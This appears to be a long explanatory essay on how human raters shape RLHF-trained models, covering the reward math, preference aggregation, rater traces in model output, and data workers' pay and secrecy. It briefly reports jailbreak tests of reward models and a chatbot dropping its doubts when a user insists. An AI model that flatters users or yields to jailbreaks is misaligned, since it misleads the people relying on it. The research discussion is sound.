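E[r(reply)] is the average score of the new model's replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's replies. The number β sets how heavily the formula penalizes this divergence. Engineers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those in its training data, and because without it the main model may give one high-scoring reply every time.

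This problem has an exact solution. The ideal model gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β). For two replies, that means

new odds of A = original odds of A × (k / (n − k))^(1/β)

If β is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to write either letter, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 to 1, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, so the ideal model writes the plain letter 98.3 percent of the time. If one rater switches, that share falls to 97.4 percent.

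How often the ideal model writes A, starting from even odds:

| Penalty β | 60 of 100 raters chose A | 59 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 67.4% | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 97.4% | 59.9% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 88.1% |

At β = 0.1, the rater who switched changed the result by less than one percentage point. An engineer who lowers β from 1 to 0.1 changes it by 38 points without consulting any rater. A single rater matters more when opinion is almost evenly divided. If the raters split 50–50, the ideal model also splits 50–50, and one more vote for A moves it to 59.9 percent for A. A rater in that position would have considerable influence over the letter but couldn't tell this from the task.

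The result also depends on the original model. If it wrote the plain letter only 1 percent of the time, the same 60 percent majority would raise that to just 37 percent. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the penalty passes the original model's biases on to the finished one, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. So the people whose text was used in pre-training can still have more influence on the finished model than the raters do.

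Xiao and colleagues also consider training with no penalty. If 51 percent of raters prefer one reply, the ideal model then gives that reply every time, and the other 49 percent's ratings have no effect on its replies. They call this extreme case "preference collapse". They propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that a 60–40 split among raters produces a 60–40 split in the model's replies. In tests on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, this reduced the mismatch between the model and the rater preferences by 29 and 41 percent. Near-unanimity therefore results from the objective that engineers chose, which they could change.

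It isn't obvious that a model's answers should split in the same proportions as its raters' choices. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that repeats it in half of its answers. Likewise, if 60 percent of raters pick the correct dose of a drug, a model that gives the correct dose nearly every time is much better than one that matches the raters. A choice between two letters is different, since sensible people could want either one. The Bradley–Terry formula treats the two cases alike because the data record only that raters disagreed, not why.

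### Where real training differs from the example

The calculation makes four assumptions that do not hold in practice: all 100 raters judge the same two replies, no other replies exist, the reward model can give each reply any score independently of the rest, and training reaches the exact optimum.

Developers often collect only one judgment per pair, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT. With a single rater, the formula gives an infinite gap. A real reward model gives a finite one because the same parameters score every reply to every prompt, so each score also depends on what other raters chose in similar cases. In practice, the "100 raters" are more like a hundred people who each judged a different letter about a different relative's business. Because the parameters are shared, one comparison also affects more scores than the example suggests, in ways that are hard to predict.

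Because a reward model scores every reply with the same parameters, it can contradict a judgment that all the raters share. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats preference training as a kind of voting. It presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that add up weighted features of a reply. For a broad family of training losses, including the standard one, there are cases in which every rater prefers one reply and the reward model still scores the other higher. This happens because training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons, and it may get a unanimous one wrong in order to fit others that count for more in the total loss. The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. Still, every standard voting rule respects a unanimous vote, so raters have a weaker guarantee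 than ordinary voters do.

Some developers reduce each set of judgments to the majority's choice before training. That often suits raters who merely extend the designers' judgment, as Coyne argues, but a 60–40 split and a 99–1 split then produce the same label. In the restaurant example, the rater who switches from A to B would change nothing, because 59 is still a majority. A rater would have an effect only if their vote determined whether an answer had a majority.

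Engineers can also stop reinforcement learning before the model reaches the optimum, which leaves minority replies more common than the formula predicts. Xiao and colleagues infer from public information that OpenAI has done this. They add that stopping early can't remove the bias entirely, because training still moves the model toward the same optimum. The 98.3 percent figure is therefore best read as the level training pushes toward, and a real model may end up well short of it.

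### Strong feelings and small groups

A comparison records which reply a rater preferred but not how much the difference mattered to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. The company that runs it asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content. After the company trains the chatbot on their choices, it mentions the grant less, which is slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money to attend college.

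Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of students are well off and lose one unit of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent gain ten. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 units. But the reward model learns only from the 80–20 split, so it scores replies higher when they leave the grant out. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that mentions the grant half the time, the ideal chatbot mentions it in about one in a million replies.

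Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as an input. Examples include a student's family income, the rater's identity, a passing mistake, and the instructions the rater was following. They prove that when hidden context affects the choices, training with the standard loss makes the reward model rank replies by their Borda count, a term taken from a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other replies. The theorem, like the 60–40 calculation, assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

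With two replies, the Borda count simply follows the majority. With three, it may not. Suppose engineers add a third reply to the restaurant request, in which the model refuses to write the letter and lectures the user about lending to family. Fifty-five of the 100 raters like the plain letter best, then the letter with the warning, then the lecture. The other 45 like the warning best, then the lecture, and the plain letter least. If engineers use every pair equally often, the results are:

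| Reply | Against plain letter | Against warning | Against lecture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letter | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Letter with warning | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Lecture | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The plain letter beats both of its rivals, but the letter with the warning gets the highest reward because nobody dislikes it much. If the engineers had left out the lecture, the plain letter would have come first, even though no rater had changed an opinion. Adding near-copies of a reply can also change the rewards of other replies, a weakness that Procaccia and colleagues proved and Halpern and colleagues describe. If the model produced five rewordings of the lecture, the warning's lead would grow. The number of rewordings depends on how engineers sampled the replies, not on what raters value.

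Halpern and colleagues observe that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable replies over those with intense but divided support, and that its critics say this rewards blandness. Sometimes a developer wants such broadly acceptable replies from a chatbot that serves millions of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A poor student who needs the grant and a fanatic who can't bear any mention of vaccines both feel strongly, but a developer can't use comparisons to distinguish either of them from someone with a mild preference.

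The result also partly supports the idea that the workforce can act as a collective check. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average satisfaction. Random slips by tired raters can therefore cancel out, given enough comparisons. Pooling judgments is much less effective at protecting a minority with a particular stake in particular replies, such as the low-income students. Adding more raters from the same population doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

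In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the average satisfaction a model achieves with the highest it could have achieved if the developer had known exactly how much each user valued each reply. They describe standard RLHF as training for a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everyone's choices combined. They prove that when each person supplies only one comparison, no method can avoid some loss in the worst case. When people choose very consistently, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best achievable, and it is far worse once they include the limit on how far training can move the model from the original. Real users may never come close to these worst cases. Haghtalab has since co-written a paper, listed in the references of *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), that seems more favorable to RLHF,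 judging by its subtitle, "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner".

Part of the loss comes from asking each rater for only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues explain that a developer then can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one divided evenly between two camps with strong opposing preferences, because both produce a 50–50 split. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell them apart, provided the developer keeps track of which answers came from the same person. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats each participant's impact on the model as something a developer can optimize, for instance to maximize average satisfaction or so that raters gain nothing by answering strategically. Workers can't make any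 of these changes themselves.

### Traces of raters in what models write

If small majorities can have such large effects, raters' habits should show up in finished models, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from the middle, all from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. The base version had only gone through pre-training, while the "instruct" version had also learned from human preferences. The instruct version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and 813 of those more often than the human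 writers of the original abstracts.

The two versions also differ in other ways, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer such words. They generated many abstracts on the same topics and selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one abstract containing many of the suspect words and one containing few. They recruited 400 participants, 90 percent of them from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Nearly half failed the attention checks or other quality tests. The rest preferred the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4 percent of the time.

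No individual would notice having such a small preference. But in the idealized model with β = 0.1, a 52.4 percent majority turns into 72 percent of the finished model's replies. Juzek and Ward suspect that something like this happened, and that nobody had connected the words with the raters because the preference was so slight. The evidence is only suggestive. "Nuanced" showed the largest increase of any word in the instruct version, yet participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced". The participants may have learned by 2025 to associate the word with AI, which Meta's raters had less reason to do, but Juzek and Ward say they would need more data to confirm this. They also can't tell whether raters like these words because of the raters' age or dialect, or because people who skim an unfamiliar text take impressive vocabulary as a sign of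 quality.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed the comparisons in seven public datasets. They trained a small neural network to find consistent differences between paired replies, had a language model describe each difference, and then estimated how much it changed a reply's chance of winning when length was equal. These are correlations, so a difference may not be what persuaded the raters, but a reward model can still learn it.

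Anthropic's 2022 comparisons were among the seven. The crowdworkers favored replies that gave direct advice over those that asked a clarifying question, by 7 percentage points, and disfavored, by 14 points, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. Given the restaurant request, a model trained on these choices would be less likely to ask how much the user can afford to lose. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research that found training on this dataset makes models overconfident. The crowdworkers presumably wanted useful answers, and nobody had asked them to make a model more confident.

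In a dataset called Community Alignment, annotators were 34 points less likely to choose replies that emphasized environmental sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. A person asking for help with a trip, for example, might have received a paragraph about eco-friendly options. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely reason for the rejections, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. They were right to reject irrelevant advice, but a reward model could learn from their choices to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in reply to someone who has asked about it.

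In the same dataset, replies with paragraphs instead of bullet points were 48 points less likely to win overall, although Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators prefer paragraphs. A model trained with a single reward model will tend to give that minority bullet points. When Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of each annotator's conversations to adjust for that person's taste in formatting, they predicted the remaining choices slightly better. They could do this only because the dataset recorded who had made each choice.

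Raters may also influence the opinions that models express, though this is harder to attribute. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, measured how models answer opinion questions. According to Xiao and colleagues, the study found that models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99 percent, even though the public was divided. In the idealized calculation with β = 0.1, a majority of just over 61 percent of raters would be enough to produce that result. The pre-training text or the developer's own rules about sensitive topics could also have produced it, so lopsided answers alone don't show whose opinions they came from. The models in that study are also long out of date.

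### Influence without control

Raters as a group clearly influence the model, but to control it they would have to be able to aim at a result and bring it about. Meta's raters may well have helped make "underscore" overused in scientific writing, but it is hard to imagine any of them intended to. Juzek and Ward call this overuse an "accidental byproduct" and remark that the people who now influence English around the world in this way have precarious jobs rather than positions of power.

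Electorates also bring about things that no voter wanted, and we still say that they control their governments to some extent. When raters compare replies that differ clearly, such as in whether they include a warning, the majority's preference carries over to the model, usually in a stronger form. That influence is not accidental. But raters can choose only among the differences the developer puts in front of them, so the way the developer generates replies determines which values they can express a preference about. Movva and colleagues compared Community Alignment with another dataset, PRISM, whose annotators had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 different models and differed mostly in style and in whether they engaged with a topic like abortion at all. Community Alignment's replies came from one model, which was asked to write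 four replies with "diverse values", and they differed more in content.

Raters could get around some of this if they acted together. In the example with three letters, the 55 people who like the plain letter best could still make it win if 36 of them pretended to prefer the lecture to the warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. But one rater who tried it alone would have almost no effect, and the 36 would have to know how everyone else was voting, which replies were being compared and how training would use their answers.

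The way engineers combine honest work can also cause accidents. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons and tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 percent of these prompts, though it was useless for judging helpfulness. One trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so for 52.4 percent, and one trained on both sets did so for 25.1 percent. The harmlessness workers' judgments were nearly enough to rule out such answers, but adding the other workers' judgments undid much of that effect.

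Movva and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of control in this research. Some of their data came from LMArena, a public website where users rather than paid workers vote on anonymous chatbots' replies. These users strongly disliked refusals, which were 31 points less likely to win, and often voted for a toxic answer over a correct refusal. A reward model trained on their votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9 percent of cases on a safety test where guessing would score 25 percent. Movva and colleagues then found the votes that showed this pattern most strongly and reversed up to 1,000 of them. The score rose to 46.2 percent, with no measurable damage to the reward model's other abilities. This took relatively few labels. One of Anthropic's prolific crowdworkers in 2022 made several times that many comparisons, but couldn't search the dataset for the ones that mattered, reverse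 other people's answers, or retrain the reward model to see what had changed.

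## What do workers know about the model and the results of their work?

A rater who prefers the letter with the warning may be correcting a model that is reckless with people's savings, or making an overcautious one worse. The two letters don't show which. To act as a check on the model, the rater would need to know at least four things:

- Whose model it is. With a name, the rater can try the finished product and consider what its owner might want from the guidelines.
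- What the rating is for. A choice may train the model, measure it, or mark an example of what it should avoid.
- How the model behaves outside the task. It may warn people only about restaurants, or about everything.
- What happened after earlier ratings. If raters favored warnings last month, the model may by now give plenty of them.

Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, which nobody could provide here, since even the engineers can't easily trace how a single comparison changed the model. But a developer can compare a model's answers to a few hundred questions about money before and after a round of training. Raters would learn much of what they need from a sentence or two about the difference.

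### What workers are told

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, tells the story of Katya. Her managers at Mercor did not tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor said it was over. She had no obvious way to find out whether her examples ever changed a model.

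Her next job was to score what seemed to be real conversations, many of them with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English. One criterion was whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. That is hard to judge without knowing what the chatbot is for, since a language tutor should probably correct mistakes that a general assistant can ignore.

Another worker, Ernest, slowed recordings of conversations to a tenth of their speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped talking. Many clips had someone saying "huh" or "I see" to a chatbot, so he assumed he was helping AI converse more naturally, but he didn't know. The same marks could help train software that transcribes meetings or monitors phone calls. Ernest might approve of one use and object to another, but he can't act on that view if he doesn't know which one he is working on.

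The division of labor also limits what workers know. In projects that Mercor calls "world-building", one team, of consultants or bankers, for example, role-plays a company and produces a hundred or more documents, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. A second team uses the documents to set tasks that a model fails, then writes rubrics and ideal answers. The first team can finish its work without seeing any of the model's responses. Workers can only guess who the customer is, or how many others are involved, from names like "Management Consulting World No. 133".

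Companies create much of this ignorance deliberately. Projects have codenames, and workers who discover the client's identity aren't allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. According to Dzieza, one Mercor agreement allowed only broad descriptions such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". Workers are so afraid of breaking these rules that they invent codenames for the codenames in public forums, such as "Poe" for a project named "Raven". The agreements can also bind workers after they leave. A data worker told AFP that an employer had failed to pay her about $900, but she couldn't name her former employer because of a non-disclosure agreement.

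Other workers know much more. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist who took work on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. She rates anonymized chats from products like Meta AI or ChatGPT. If a user asked for a cover letter, she checks that the reply used the right experience and tone. Because she knows the product, she could open it herself and see how it handles a different cover letter. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes a reporter who has worked for Meta and who compared AI to a car in which "humans would be the fuel". The reporter may not have meant this, but the comparison also fits because AI development depends on these workers and they don't decide its direction.

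Raters who know which product they are grading may still be seeing its past behavior. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, graded conversations with one of the major chatbots from 1 to 5, using a "bible" of how it should respond. In *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), Fowler recalls that the replies dated from a time when the chatbot readily told users that they had autism or that their father was bipolar. A low score for such a reply may still provide a useful example of what to avoid, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot still responds this way. Fowler recognized that the replies were old, but a rater who didn't might think the problem was current.

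Fowler also had little chance to see the results of her work. According to her account, excerpted in Longreads, she went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. If the projects ran one after another, each lasted less than two weeks on average.

The contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily probably see more than any of these people. Cox reports that the prompts they review can include whole conversations. They could notice, for example, that ChatGPT dropped its doubts about the restaurant once the user insisted, which is what someone checking for sycophancy needs to see. They know whose model it is and some of what OpenAI wants from the ratings, such as a chatbot that doesn't present itself as human. But even a whole conversation doesn't show them how ChatGPT treats other users or whether last month's ratings made a difference.

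### What raters could learn from each other

ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so a fault that any one rater rarely sees can still affect many people. Suppose the model wrongly encourages someone to stop taking a medicine in one conversation in 100,000. If each user has one conversation a week, this happens about 9,000 times a week. Suppose also that each contractor reads 50 conversations a day, 250 days a year. Each would read 12,500 conversations a year and have about a 12 percent chance of seeing the fault even once. Fewer than one in a hundred contractors would see it at least twice and perhaps suspect a pattern.

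Together, though, the 500 contractors would see about 62 cases a year. This supports the idea of the workforce as a collective check, because the group has evidence that almost none of its members has individually. But someone has to compare the cases. The developer can do this by searching the ratings and comments, while the contractors can do it only if they are able to talk to each other about what they have read.

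Vendors can make it hard for workers to compare what they notice. Lindsay, an illustrator, worked with about 5,000 others on a Mercor project that tagged Instagram videos for Meta. In November 2025, Mercor ended the project and invited the workers to another, called Nova, which turned out to be the same job. Dzieza writes that when they arrived, all but two of the Slack channels were gone, including the ones for support and help, and workers could no longer send each other direct messages. Mercor may have only wanted to reduce Slack traffic, but workers who noticed something odd in the videos had fewer ways to ask whether anyone else had seen it.

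Raters also see a sample that somebody else has chosen. Developers sometimes want only prompts that their models can't yet handle, so vendors pay workers to write these "stumpers". People who do this for weeks may know a model's weaknesses better than some of its engineers do. They learn, for instance, that a model that can solve advanced physics problems may tell someone to change between two train lines that don't connect. But because they collect only failures, they can't tell from this work how often ordinary users encounter them.

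Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate, told Nieman Lab that her work for Outlier had convinced her it would be "a really, really long time" before models could truly write like humans. All the Outlier contributors in the article said their work involved a lot of fact-checking, including catching things the models had made up. This work teaches people a lot about what models get wrong, but much less about what they get right or how fast they are improving.

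### Who decides what to disclose

What workers learn depends on whoever designs the task, as well as on the vendor's rules. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, studied people who had posted data tasks for AI systems on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Appen. Rothschild and 51 graduate students conducted 87 interviews between November 2022 and January 2023, and the researchers kept the 52 that were relevant and of usable quality. The people who posted tasks often had naive or untested ideas about who the workers were and what they could do. They selected workers using improvised qualification tests that took little account of expertise.

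Rothschild and colleagues think this wastes what workers know. The people who label a dataset have read it more closely than anyone else, so they are in the best position to notice problems, such as that it barely includes some group of people. But to report a problem, a worker has to reach someone with the power to decide, usually through a third-party platform and from a much weaker position. The interviews took place just as ChatGPT came out and concern task platforms rather than large vendors, so they may not describe a company like Mercor well. Still, the basic mismatch seems likely to persist. Workers know the data and the developer knows the model, but checking the model's values requires knowledge of both.

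Rothschild and colleagues build on research by Miceli and colleagues into power in data annotation. They cite a 2020 paper by Miceli, Schuessler and Yang for the finding that power relations in the field favor those who commission the work, and a 2022 paper by Miceli and Posada for the claim that workers are experts on their data but platforms often ignore or silence them. In another 2022 paper, Miceli, Posada and Yang discuss the habit of treating annotators mainly as a possible source of bias. That habit may help explain the secrecy, since telling workers as little as possible looks like good scientific practice if their perspective is seen as contaminating the data.

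Even information that workers need for their own protection doesn't reach them reliably. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers from universities and companies, recruited through LinkedIn, publications and referrals, about how they decide whether to warn workers about distressing material. The paper opens with a composite of documented cases, in which a worker clicks "Start" on a task titled "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages to a suicide hotline.

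The designers had no shared standards for such warnings. They relied on their own assumptions about what would harm people, and often learned of harm only from indirect signs after the work was finished. Many thought that disclosing risks would lower data quality. Qian and colleagues conclude that responsibility is spread across designers, platforms and institutions, so nobody clearly owns it. Twenty-three interviews can't establish how common any of this is. A report on how the model changed after training takes much more effort than a one-sentence warning about a task the designer already knows, and workers have a weaker claim to it. If even warnings depend on the conscience of individual designers, such reports are unlikely to appear unless somebody requires them.

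### What blind rating, trade secrets and privacy justify

Withholding some information from raters improves their ratings. Raters who know which of two replies came from their client's model may favor that reply, and raters who know what result the researchers want may give ratings that produce it. For the same reason, medical researchers often don't tell patients or doctors who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo.

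This is a good reason to hide which model wrote which reply, what other raters chose and what the developer hopes to find until the rater has answered, but not to hide that information forever. In a drug trial, the researchers learn at the end who got which treatment. In many trials, an independent committee also examines the unblinded results during the trial and can recommend stopping if the drug is hurting people. The committee oversees the trial, and the blinded doctors supply its evidence. A developer can reasonably ask raters to work blinded, as the doctors do, but then someone else has to oversee the work, as the committee does.

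Feedback could also distort the next round of ratings. Raters who hear that the model now warns too much may start marking down every warning, including the good ones. To avoid this, a developer can keep one group of raters uninformed and use their ratings to measure the model, while telling the other raters the results of their work.

Developers also have a real interest in protecting trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements become less reliable as more people learn a secret. If each of 10,000 contractors has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99 percent. Some contractors also move quickly between platforms, as Fowler did, and may later work for a rival. So a developer has good reason not to tell thousands of people about an unreleased model or the abilities it plans to train next.

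The argument is much weaker for a product that is already public. The contractors on Project Lily know that they are rating ChatGPT, and Lindsay knew that the Instagram videos were for Meta, so companies can evidently run large projects without hiding the client. Codenames also don't always hide the client. In an article from the Pulitzer Center, a reporter describes joining online support groups for workers on a fact-checking project called "Uolo" at the vendor Appen. The workers' screenshots, along with training documents and addresses from Facebook's internal system, showed that the work was for Meta. A determined competitor could presumably identify a client the same way, while a worker who just does the tasks might never find out who it is.

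Trade secrecy is also an odd reason to forbid workers to discuss the client with colleagues on the same project, who are bound by the same kind of agreement. The ban limits how much any one leaker knows, but it also prevents conversations in which workers might discover that 62 seemingly isolated oddities are the same fault.

User privacy is the most serious of the three interests, because the people it protects have usually agreed to little. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) describes contractors who repeatedly came across phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details in conversations with Meta's chatbot. OpenAI hides usernames from its reviewers and tries to remove personal information, but acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine "some contractor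 somewhere" is analyzing their chats.

Privacy therefore justifies removing names and contact details, and perhaps showing raters no more of a conversation than they need. But a rater who sees only the final reply can't tell whether the model changed its advice under pressure. Privacy also rules out some of the knowledge that would matter most, such as whether the user lost their savings on the restaurant. Raters shouldn't learn that unless the user agrees to be asked.

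Most of what raters would need to know about the model isn't private in this way. For example, a developer could tell raters what share of the model's replies about money mentioned risk before and after a round of training. Those figures contain no information about any particular user, and they can't bias ratings the raters have already given. Once both versions of the model have been public, the figures are hardly a trade secret, since anyone with an account could have estimated them by asking each version the same hundred questions. A developer may have practical reasons for withholding such figures, such as the work of preparing them, but blind rating, trade secrets and privacy don't justify it.

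## Do pay, time limits and short contracts leave room for careful judgment?

Raters who knew exactly how the model had been behaving would still need time to use that knowledge. To choose between the two letters to the brother, a rater might reread the request for signs of doubt, look up how often new restaurants fail, and consider whether a warning would help the user or only annoy them. That could easily take fifteen minutes, and a rater who has only five minutes will probably judge by length and tone.

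Financial pressure, like tiredness or boredom, can limit what Sterz and colleagues call self-control. Raters are less free to think longer if they lose money by doing so, or to give an unusual answer if they might lose the job over it.

### A survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes these conditions in the United States. The union's members work for Google's parent company and its contractors. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

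Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median week of 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said their employer paid them for this time. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would average $11.76 an hour.

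AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that 87 percent of respondents "regularly" get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. That figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". Twenty percent said it happened several times a day, 26 percent several times a week, and 37 percent at least once a month. A more careful summary would be that nearly half of respondents get such tasks every week.

Employers gave 69 percent of respondents an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those respondents, or over a third of the whole sample, said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third of respondents said they frequently skipped or escalated tasks every week because of the time limit. Skipping protects accuracy, but the longest and hardest tasks may then go to the workers most willing to rush them.

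The survey can't show how common any of this is among data workers generally. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to see and answer it. The organizers also had a cause to promote. In Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the press release for the survey, the union's president wrote that "the solution to this organized greed is organized labor". Some figures are also reported carelessly, such as the share of respondents whose employer had suspended them, which appears as "nearly a quarter (31%)".

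The most important limitation for the question of careful judgment is that nobody checked the ratings. Workers said in the survey that they felt rushed, but this doesn't show that they judged badly. The interviewees' accounts of how vendors pay them are more useful because they include specific rules, and workers at different vendors described similar ones.

### What a timer rewards

A Telus worker explained that the company pays for a task's estimated time, however long the task takes. If the estimate for reviewing a YouTube video is five minutes and the worker spends ten, the worker gets paid for five. At $14 an hour, the wage that two other Telus workers reported, those five minutes earn $1.17. A worker who takes ten minutes therefore earns $7 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The worker added that a video could be three hours long. Watching all of it for the same $1.17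 would pay 39 cents an hour.

According to a former worker, some projects on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, had a harsher rule. If a worker went over a task's maximum time, the task expired and the worker was paid nothing. Suppose the limit is one hour, and a rater who has spent 55 minutes on a long reply notices a claim that would take another ten minutes to check. The rater would lose all pay for the task by checking it.

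The same worker described adversarial testing in which testers had two hours to make the model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. A tester paid this way has good reason to repeat tricks that worked before or to report a trivial slip as misbehavior. The vendor also pays nothing for one of the most useful results, that the model withstood two hours of honest effort. A developer that counts only the successful attacks could easily misjudge how often attacks succeed.

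Sudden suspension gives workers a reason to avoid risks. Of the respondents whose employer had suspended them, 88 percent went unpaid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months, with no formal way to appeal, until one of the worker's favorite managers got it lifted. Only 14 percent of respondents said their employer had made completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97 percent accuracy using documents that didn't cover many of the replies they saw.

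Under a rule like that, if a reviewer checks 100 ratings, the rater can differ on at most three. A rater who thinks the reviewer is wrong about warnings would be wise to go along with the reviewer anyway and save those three for honest mistakes. If the vendor mixes in golden questions, tasks whose answers it already knows, the rater can't tell which tasks these are and has to give the safest answer on every one. On a five-point scale, the middle score is often the safest, because it can't be more than two points off.

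Appealing also takes time. Another former Outlier worker, a business specialist, recalled being marked down by a reviewer who wasn't a business specialist. Managers advised the worker to raise the average by doing more tasks rather than appeal. That was probably sound financial advice, but it meant the specialist's opinion didn't affect the result.

Flexible hours can leave more room for careful judgment. Many respondents valued being able to work from home, take breaks and set their own hours, and some had illnesses or caring duties that ruled out an ordinary workplace. A rater who can stop when tired has more control over their work than one on a fixed shift, but only if enough work is available later, which it often isn't on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Krista Pawloski, who works there, said people left their computers on overnight and started at 3 a.m. when good jobs appeared.

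### Unpaid time, dependence and the specialists

Unpaid time is a problem well beyond the United States. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on the platform and were not paid for 7.8 of them, or 34 percent. These figures are also workers' own estimates. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) avoids this weakness, though its wage figures are out of date. It used software installed by 100 Mechanical Turk workers to record what they did over 40,903 tasks. Their median wage was $3.76 an hour counting only the tasks, and $2.83 counting the time they also spent finding work, writing to clients and managing payments.

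How much this pressure affects workers' judgment depends on how badly they need the money. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes research led by Ter Hoeven on platform data workers in Europe, which included 137 interviews and a short survey with more than 5,000 responses. About 8 percent of the workers depended entirely on this work, while 45 percent of those in the American survey had no other job. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because Ter Hoeven distributed the survey as a paid microtask, which would reach many occasional users. Still, someone who does a few tasks in the evening can afford to lose some pay by rating slowly or giving an answer that a reviewer may reject, but someone who relies on the same tasks to pay rent often can't.

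Specialists earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. In early December, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour, based on 3,262 rates across 49 platforms. The site is a job board that earns referral fees, and advertised rates may differ from actual earnings. For roles in law, medicine and finance, its *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median rate of $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another.

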